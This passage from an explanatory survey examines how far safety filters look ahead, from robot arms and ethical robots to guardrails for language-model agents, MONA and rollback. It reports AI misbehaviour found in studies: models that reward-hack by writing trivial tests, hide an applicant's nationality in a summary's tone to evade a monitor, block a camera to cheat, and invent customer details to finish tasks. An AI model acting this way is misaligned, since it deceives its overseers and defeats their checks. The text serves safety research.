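Without a filter, a longer planning horizon made the arm much safer, because this planner had to avoid collisions and could now detect them earlier. This case resembles the version of the two-route example in which harm is heavily penalized. With the filter, safety depended much less on the planner's horizon, as Wang and colleagues expected. The filter helped most when the horizon was short and added nothing when it was 15 steps.

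The fall from 90 to 82 per cent at the longest horizon could be chance, since a difference of that size isn't unusual with 100 runs each. But longer plans may have left less room for error. In the filtered runs without a collision, the arm's average distance from the obstacle shrank from 17.9 centimetres with a 6-step horizon to 15.2 centimetres with a 15-step horizon.

Putting the safe set inside the planner should in theory prevent every collision, whatever the horizon, but this version failed in 83 of 500 runs. In 72 of those failures, the collision came after the solver had failed to find a plan ending in the safe set, even though the learned value still rated the arm's state as safe. On a real arm, with a virtual obstacle and a horizon of 12 steps, this version avoided collisions in 8 out of 10 runs, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for the planner alone.

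Experiments that vary both horizons at once are hard to find and may not exist. Brorholt and colleagues varied the shield's horizon but kept the agent's discount factor at 0.9, while Wang and colleagues varied only the planner's horizon. The planner in the arm experiment also had to avoid the same harm the filter was meant to prevent. These results therefore don't show what a planner that looks further ahead does when it would gain by causing harm beyond the filter's horizon.

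### Vetoes that interrupt a longer plan

When a planner plans a long sequence of actions, a filter can also cause trouble by blocking one in the middle. Suppose a car pulls out to overtake a truck, and its filter then blocks the acceleration it needs to pass. The car is now in the oncoming lane without a plan. A filter with a valid safe set would have made sure the car could get back to its lane before letting it pull out, but a filter that looks only a short way ahead might not have.

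An interruption by the filter can ruin the task even when the system stays safe. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues studied this with diffusion policies, neural networks that learn from human demonstrations and generate a sequence of robot actions at a time. If a filter pushes the robot aside to avoid an obstacle, the robot may end up in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy behaves unpredictably.

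The filter converts the sequence of actions into one smooth movement and checks up to a thousand times per second whether the robot could still stop along that path in time. If not, it brakes the robot without changing the path, and the robot continues when the way is clear. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

They tested this on three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, 100 times each. These are the success rates when the robot had to be stationary in any possible collision:

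| Filter | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same movement planning, no safety braking | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking, one action at a time | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| Braking along the whole planned path | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |

Braking along the path barely lowered success compared with the same system without safety braking. Treating each action as a separate goal lowered success a lot, even though that filter braked too. When the rules allowed gentle contact, success averaged 44 per cent for single actions and 72 per cent for the whole path. All these figures are below the 91 per cent the policy achieved with a different, unsafe controller. Römer and colleagues attribute most of that gap to small errors in converting the gripper's intended position into joint angles.

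The very low score for the barrier filter comes from one implementation and a policy that performs badly in unfamiliar positions. A planner that replans from its current position, like the one in the robot-arm experiment, should be affected less. Braking is a safe response here because a stationary robot counts as safe even if something touches it, but it wouldn't work for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

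A filter can also use the planner's expected actions to avoid unnecessary corrections. When a simulated cart and pole were already following a safe path, the multi-step filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed did not intervene. A filter with an added penalty to smooth its output pulled the cart well away from that path.

Training the planner with the filter in place is another way to reduce conflicts. Oh and colleagues note earlier findings that a planner that doesn't account for its filter can cause chattering. In their optimality result, the planner avoids this because it learns from what happens after each proposal, including any change the filter makes. The result does not cover a planner trained without a filter and given one later.

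### Shortening the planner's horizon instead

If designers can't extend the filter's reach, they can limit how far ahead the planner's training rewards it for planning. Farquhar and colleagues' method is called *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). It isn't a filter and blocks no actions. Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts all future rewards, MONA trains an agent to choose the action that maximises only

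r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer understands why they are useful.

In the first version of the two-route example, a MONA agent ignores route B's delayed 10 points, so it takes route B only if the overseer rates that route more than 5 points higher than route A. In the second version, route B gives its 10 points at once, and the agent takes it unless the overseer rates it more than 5 points lower. A short horizon alone would therefore make the second version more dangerous, and the overseer's foresight has to compensate.

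Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no training incentive to influence later states or rewards. So it gains nothing from setting up a *multi-step reward hack*, an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through several steps, none of them sufficient alone. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

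The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model received a lower training reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

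In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. By design, the correct answers matched the applicant's nationality every time and their finances only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely penalised it. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

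The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents with longer horizons used this trick more often. However, when the overseer's judgements were noisy, agents with very short horizons often couldn't do the task. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon before it began to cheat. A safe horizon for the planner therefore depends on how many steps the harmful strategy takes, which designers usually don't know in advance.

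*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original data for neural-network agents in this grid. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA led to cheating in 0 per cent and intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

Agents trained with MONA miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. MONA also doesn't prevent harmful tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first.

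A shorter horizon does not always make an agent behave better. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns a total of 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. An agent can also carry out the first half of a harmful strategy by accident and then need only a short horizon to finish it.

MONA's approval step is also a weak point. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each loan summary, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. An overseer who waits to see the results before approving restores the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

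Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid with a learned one. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases and mostly failed at the task. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have trained long enough.

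## How far ahead do filters on ethical robots and language-model agents look?

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge whether an action is a good idea before seeing its results. Some roboticists have tried to build a limited version of that judgement into a filter, so that a robot follows ethical rules as well as avoiding collisions. One well-known design checks each action against written rules, and another simulates each action's consequences.

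### Testing an action against rules

Around 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of an *ethical governor*, a filter for armed robots. It sits between the robot's controller and its weapons and checks every proposal to use lethal force. Its rules come from the laws of war and the mission's orders, written in a logical form that a computer can test. One rule prohibits attacks on targets close to a cultural landmark.

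In each cycle, the governor turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is in the kill zone" and checks them against the rules. It suppresses the attack if any prohibition applies or if no rule requires one. Otherwise, it selects the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage without breaking a prohibition. If the damage is too high given the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

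The governor therefore looks one action ahead. It estimates the blast of a single weapon from fixed radii and does not predict anything that happens later. If a strike cut the power supply of a hospital several miles away, the governor would allow it unless someone had written a rule about power lines.

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. When the drone found soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, the governor blocked the attack. When it found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi, the governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. In both scenarios, the software applied its rules as written. The demonstration gives no error rate and depends on the assumption that the robot can reliably tell combatants from civilians.

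### Simulating the consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a *consequence engine*, which simulates a robot's possible next actions and rates how dangerous each would be. Their illustration has a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. Danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
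| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the person, in this case bumping into them before they reach the hole.

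On Robohub, Winfield describes the basic version as a filter that removes unsafe actions and lets the robot's usual controller choose among the rest. The ethical version can also make the robot leave its task to rescue someone. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Winfield and Vanderelst contrast this use of simulation with ethical frameworks that verify logic statements.

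The experiments used small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. Every half second, the engine simulated 10 seconds into the future. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, which allowed 300 simulated seconds per decision, or about 30 candidate actions. Looking 60 seconds ahead would have cut the number of candidates to five. Each candidate was a move to a single point, so the engine didn't simulate plans that change course partway.

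On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When a second robot, standing in for a person, headed for the hole, the first robot always intercepted it. When two such robots headed for the hole at once, the first robot rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent.

Short lookahead probably didn't cause the failed rescues. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, the robot detected the danger to both others after 5.7 seconds and missed its last chance to help at 10.5 seconds. It had nearly five seconds to act, but it had no rule for choosing between them and tried to reach both. A rule to commit to one rescue might have helped more than a longer simulation.

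The simulated "people" were also unusually predictable. They drove straight ahead and couldn't detect the hole, whereas a real pedestrian might notice it and stop.

### Guardrails that judge the current call

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, for example to read a file, send an email or change a booking. Developers usually call the safety filters for such agents *guardrails*. A reactive guardrail checks the proposed tool call, while a predictive one also estimates what the call might lead to.

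*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each call looks routine on its own, but together they expose confidential data. Preventing this takes memory more than foresight, because nothing leaks until the agent creates the link. A filter with H = 1 could block that call if it kept track of where the file came from.

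Foresight matters when the last chance to prevent a harm comes well before the harm occurs. Suppose an agent deletes a backup that looks unused, and the disk it backed up fails a month later. By then the task is over, and the filter has no tool call left to block.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested a guardrail that judges one action at a time. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer and must follow company rules, such as checking the customer's identity before changing anything. A language model, the verifier, checked each action the agent proposed. The agent had three attempts per turn, and if the verifier rejected all three, the system carried out the last one anyway.

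A conversation could last at most 15 turns with one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and 30 with the other, GLM-4-9B. (These are limits on the conversation and don't measure the length of the tasks.) With a verifier that had the company's rules, the results were:

| Model | Domain | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.5% | 0.6% |
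| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the retail tests with GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of non-compliant proposals, but the agent completed almost no tasks safely. No combination of model, domain and guardrail achieved a safe completion rate above 5.3 per cent.

This is partly because the agents rarely recovered from a rejection. The verifier could reject a call but had no backup plan to replace it, and after nearly 85 per cent of interventions the agent found no compliant alternative and looped or stalled. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completed tasks from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, but raising it further, to as many as 80 turns, produced no further gain.

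Many violations also got past the verifier. When one customer didn't want to share personal details, an agent without a verifier looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. An audit found invented details of this kind in 93.7 per cent of all retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B, including runs with a verifier. The verifier's 94 per cent catch rate for non-compliant proposals probably leaves out most of these details. If they made up the 6 per cent that the verifier missed, it would have had to reject thousands of other proposals in the retail runs alone, but Sah and colleagues recorded only about 2,400 rejections or short series of rejections across all their tests.

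They propose a simple check that every customer or order number in a tool call has already appeared in the results of an earlier call. This check, too, requires memory but no lookahead.

The guardrails also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of the main finding as very low because no independent study has replicated the figures. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might recover from rejections much more often.

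### Guardrails that predict

DreamGuard, the guardrail that Lin and colleagues built, compresses the history of a run into a fixed-size list of numbers and predicts how the proposed tool call would change it. From the predicted state, it calculates two scores, one estimating whether the call would cause harm directly and the other whether risk is building towards a later harm.

To train the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the steps before each harmful call. If the harmful call is d calls away, the label is

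exp(−(d − 1)/1.5) for d = 1, 2 or 3, and 0 for anything further away

This gives 1 for the step just before the harmful call, 0.51 for two steps before it and 0.26 for three steps before it. So DreamGuard simulates only one call, but training rewards it for detecting harm up to three calls later. Its intended effective horizon is four calls, counting the current one.

When it runs, DreamGuard averages the risk score over recent steps, so that several weak signs can add up. It blocks a call if the score for direct harm is high enough. If only the combined score is high, it puts the call on hold. Lin and colleagues tested it on recorded runs from four benchmarks:

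| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged by mistake | Average steps before the harmful call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.63 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.33 |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.27 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.61 |

DreamGuard gives long advance warning only on SafetyDrift, which supplied the training data and is the only one of the four benchmarks designed around risks that build up slowly. The average warning of 3.63 steps is also longer than the three steps the labels cover, so DreamGuard must often have intervened at steps whose label was zero, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the kinds of task that often go wrong. The percentages are consistent with a test set of just 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so I wouldn't read much into small differences.

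In a live test, DreamGuard raised the safety rate on 48 unsafe cases from 19 to 73 per cent. The rate of useful results on 52 harmless cases fell from 94 to 90 per cent. The agent could take at most six steps per case, so the test couldn't include a harm that occurs at step 50. When DreamGuard stops an action, it doesn't suggest a safer one.

Other guardrails use a language model to predict the consequences. *SafePred* (2026) describes one that warns of both short-term and long-term risks for agents that operate computers. Its reliability is limited by the model's reasoning and the written safety policy. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check, compared with about 0.025 seconds for DreamGuard.

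Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether predictions of this kind are accurate and whether agents use them well. Seven models predicted whether the current action or any of the next five (the next two in simulated household tasks) would break a safety rule. Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the current one, even though their overall accuracy stayed about the same. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 per cent of actions are risky, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95 per cent accurate even though it detects none of the risky ones.

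The correct answers came from recordings of what an agent had done, so the scoring marks a model wrong when it predicts a danger that the agent happened to avoid. Some of the drop may come from difficulty predicting an agent's next five actions rather than difficulty recognising a risk.

In live tests on office-style digital tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared agents without predictions with agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

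| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, with check | Completion, no prediction | Completion, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The check made all four agents safer but required processing about six times as much text. On the household tasks, the share of confirmed safe successes rose only for Gemini, from 20 to 33 per cent, and fell for the other three. When agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, two of the four became less safe on the digital tasks.

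Another experiment gives reason to doubt that foresight explains the improvement in the table. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and completion fell by about 10 points. When they inverted the predictions, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so a guardrail can score well on safety just by keeping the agent from finishing tasks.

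They also tried running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment before allowing it. This nearly eliminates prediction error for one step. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues start from the uncertainty in the model itself. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a filter considers many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as observations Z come in. Let P(i) be the starting probability of theory i, and let i* be the true theory. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the updated probability of the true theory never falls below δP(i*). It follows that, at every step and for every action,

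true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories i, of P(i | Z) × P(harm | i, action) / (δP(i*))

The filter can calculate the right-hand side without knowing which theory is true, but the designer has to assume a value for P(i*). If that value is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the denominator is 0.0005. If a theory with an updated probability of 0.001 then gives the action a 50 per cent chance of causing harm, the bound is 100 per cent, which is useless. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, every theory's probability multiplied by its predicted chance of harm must be at most 0.000005.

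Bengio and colleagues also prove that the true theory stays in the filter's set of plausible theories if the threshold for dropping a theory is below δP(i*). The filter can then use the highest chance of harm that any theory in the set predicts, which would be at least 50 per cent in this example.

This approach handles model error in a principled way, but it doesn't specify how far ahead to look. If "harm" means harm in the next step, the bound covers only that step. If it means harm within a year, the theories must predict a year of human behaviour, and one plausible theory that predicts disaster is enough to block the action. The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't among those the filter uses.

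### Comparing lookahead with the length of agents' tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is the time human experts need for tasks that the agent completes half of the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

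Next to these figures, the lookahead of the filters seems tiny:

| System | How far it looks or works | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical governor | 1 | weapon release |
| Consequence engine of Winfield and colleagues | 10 | simulated seconds |
| Verifier of Sah and colleagues | 1 | proposed action |
| DreamGuard of Lin and colleagues | 1 simulated, 4 in training labels | tool calls |
| Predictors tested by Zhao and colleagues | up to 6 | recorded actions |
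| Recent agents, according to Faisal | about a week | human working time |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, however, because human working time measures a task's difficulty, not the time the agent takes, the number of calls it makes or the delay before a harm. One tool call can read a single line of a file or start a program that runs all night. If an agent made one call for every minute of human work, a 40-hour task would take 2,400 calls, and six calls would be 0.25 per cent of the total. At one call per hour of human work, six calls would be 15 per cent.

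Even the time a task takes a human is not a uniform scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

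The human times are also least certain for the long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

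A 50 per cent success rate would also be useless for a safety filter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent reliability would take many more tasks, and very short ones. So we know roughly the length of task an agent can complete half the time, but not how far ahead it can reliably foresee a harm.

The figures do show that agents now work on tasks in which many delayed harms could occur. As with the planners in the previous section, whether an agent causes such harm depends on both its goals and how far ahead it plans. An agent can also finish a week's work one step at a time without planning a week ahead.

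### What agents lack that cars have

The filter for the braking car had a short list of variables, a clear failure set and reliable physics. There are no agreed equivalents for an agent doing office work. The relevant state might include files, access rights, what a customer has agreed to and who has already read an email, and much of this never appears in the agent's records.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues had two people independently mark the first harmful step in runs from three of their benchmarks. The two chose exactly the same step in 80 to 88 per cent of runs and disagreed in the rest, even though these were prepared tests with written labelling rules. Arkin and colleagues had to invent a table of how much collateral damage each level of military importance would justify. Control theory can't supply the numbers in such a table, though a filter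 can apply them consistently.

People's reactions are harder to predict than a vehicle's braking. Whether a message causes harm may depend on who forwards it, whether a manager notices a mistake and how a regulator reacts. A filter that assumed the worst about all these people would block nearly everything, just as worst-case assumptions make robots freeze in a crowd.

Many tasks also have no terminal safe set, because stopping can do harm. The ethical governor treats holding fire as safe, which is reasonable for a drone on a hunting mission. But in the example of the hole, the person falls in if the robot stands still. An office agent that stops after cancelling a customer's flight but before booking the replacement leaves the customer stranded.

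### Undoing actions instead of predicting them

A filter that can't predict a harm may still be able to ensure that someone can reverse it. For example, users can recover a file from a recycle bin, and a database can collect a series of changes and make them permanent only at the end. The option to restore an earlier state works like a backup plan, provided that state was safe and the harm hasn't yet happened. A filter could then allow reversible actions and examine only irreversible ones.

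Suppose an action stays reversible for a time W, someone notices the problem after a time T, and putting it right takes a time U. Rollback works only if

T + U ≤ W

If deleted files stay in the bin for 30 days, a file that an agent deletes by mistake can be restored when a colleague misses it after a week, but not when an auditor asks for it at the end of the year. The filter doesn't have to predict anything in the first case. Extending W from 30 days to a year would solve the second, and may be much easier than building a model that predicts a year of office life.

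A series of reversible actions can end in an irreversible one. Suppose an agent copies customer records to a new system and then deletes the old ones to save space. The copying is reversible as long as the old records exist. The deletion looks harmless because there are two copies, but if the new one is corrupt, the data are gone. The filter therefore has to treat an action as irreversible if it removes the means of undoing an earlier one.

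Designers can also put a check at the point where changes become permanent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies the precision of such "commit guards" for tool-using agents, meaning the share of blocked changes that needed blocking. As the title suggests, a change based on out-of-date information isn't necessarily dangerous, so a guard that blocked every such change would block too many.

Rollback restores computer records much better than it restores the outside world. A company can refund a payment, but it can't make a recipient forget an email. Holding each email for ten minutes before sending it gives someone a chance to stop it, but slows the agent down. Other people's actions can also make a mistake impossible to undo. If an agent cancels the wrong flight, it can rebook the same seat only if nobody else has taken it.
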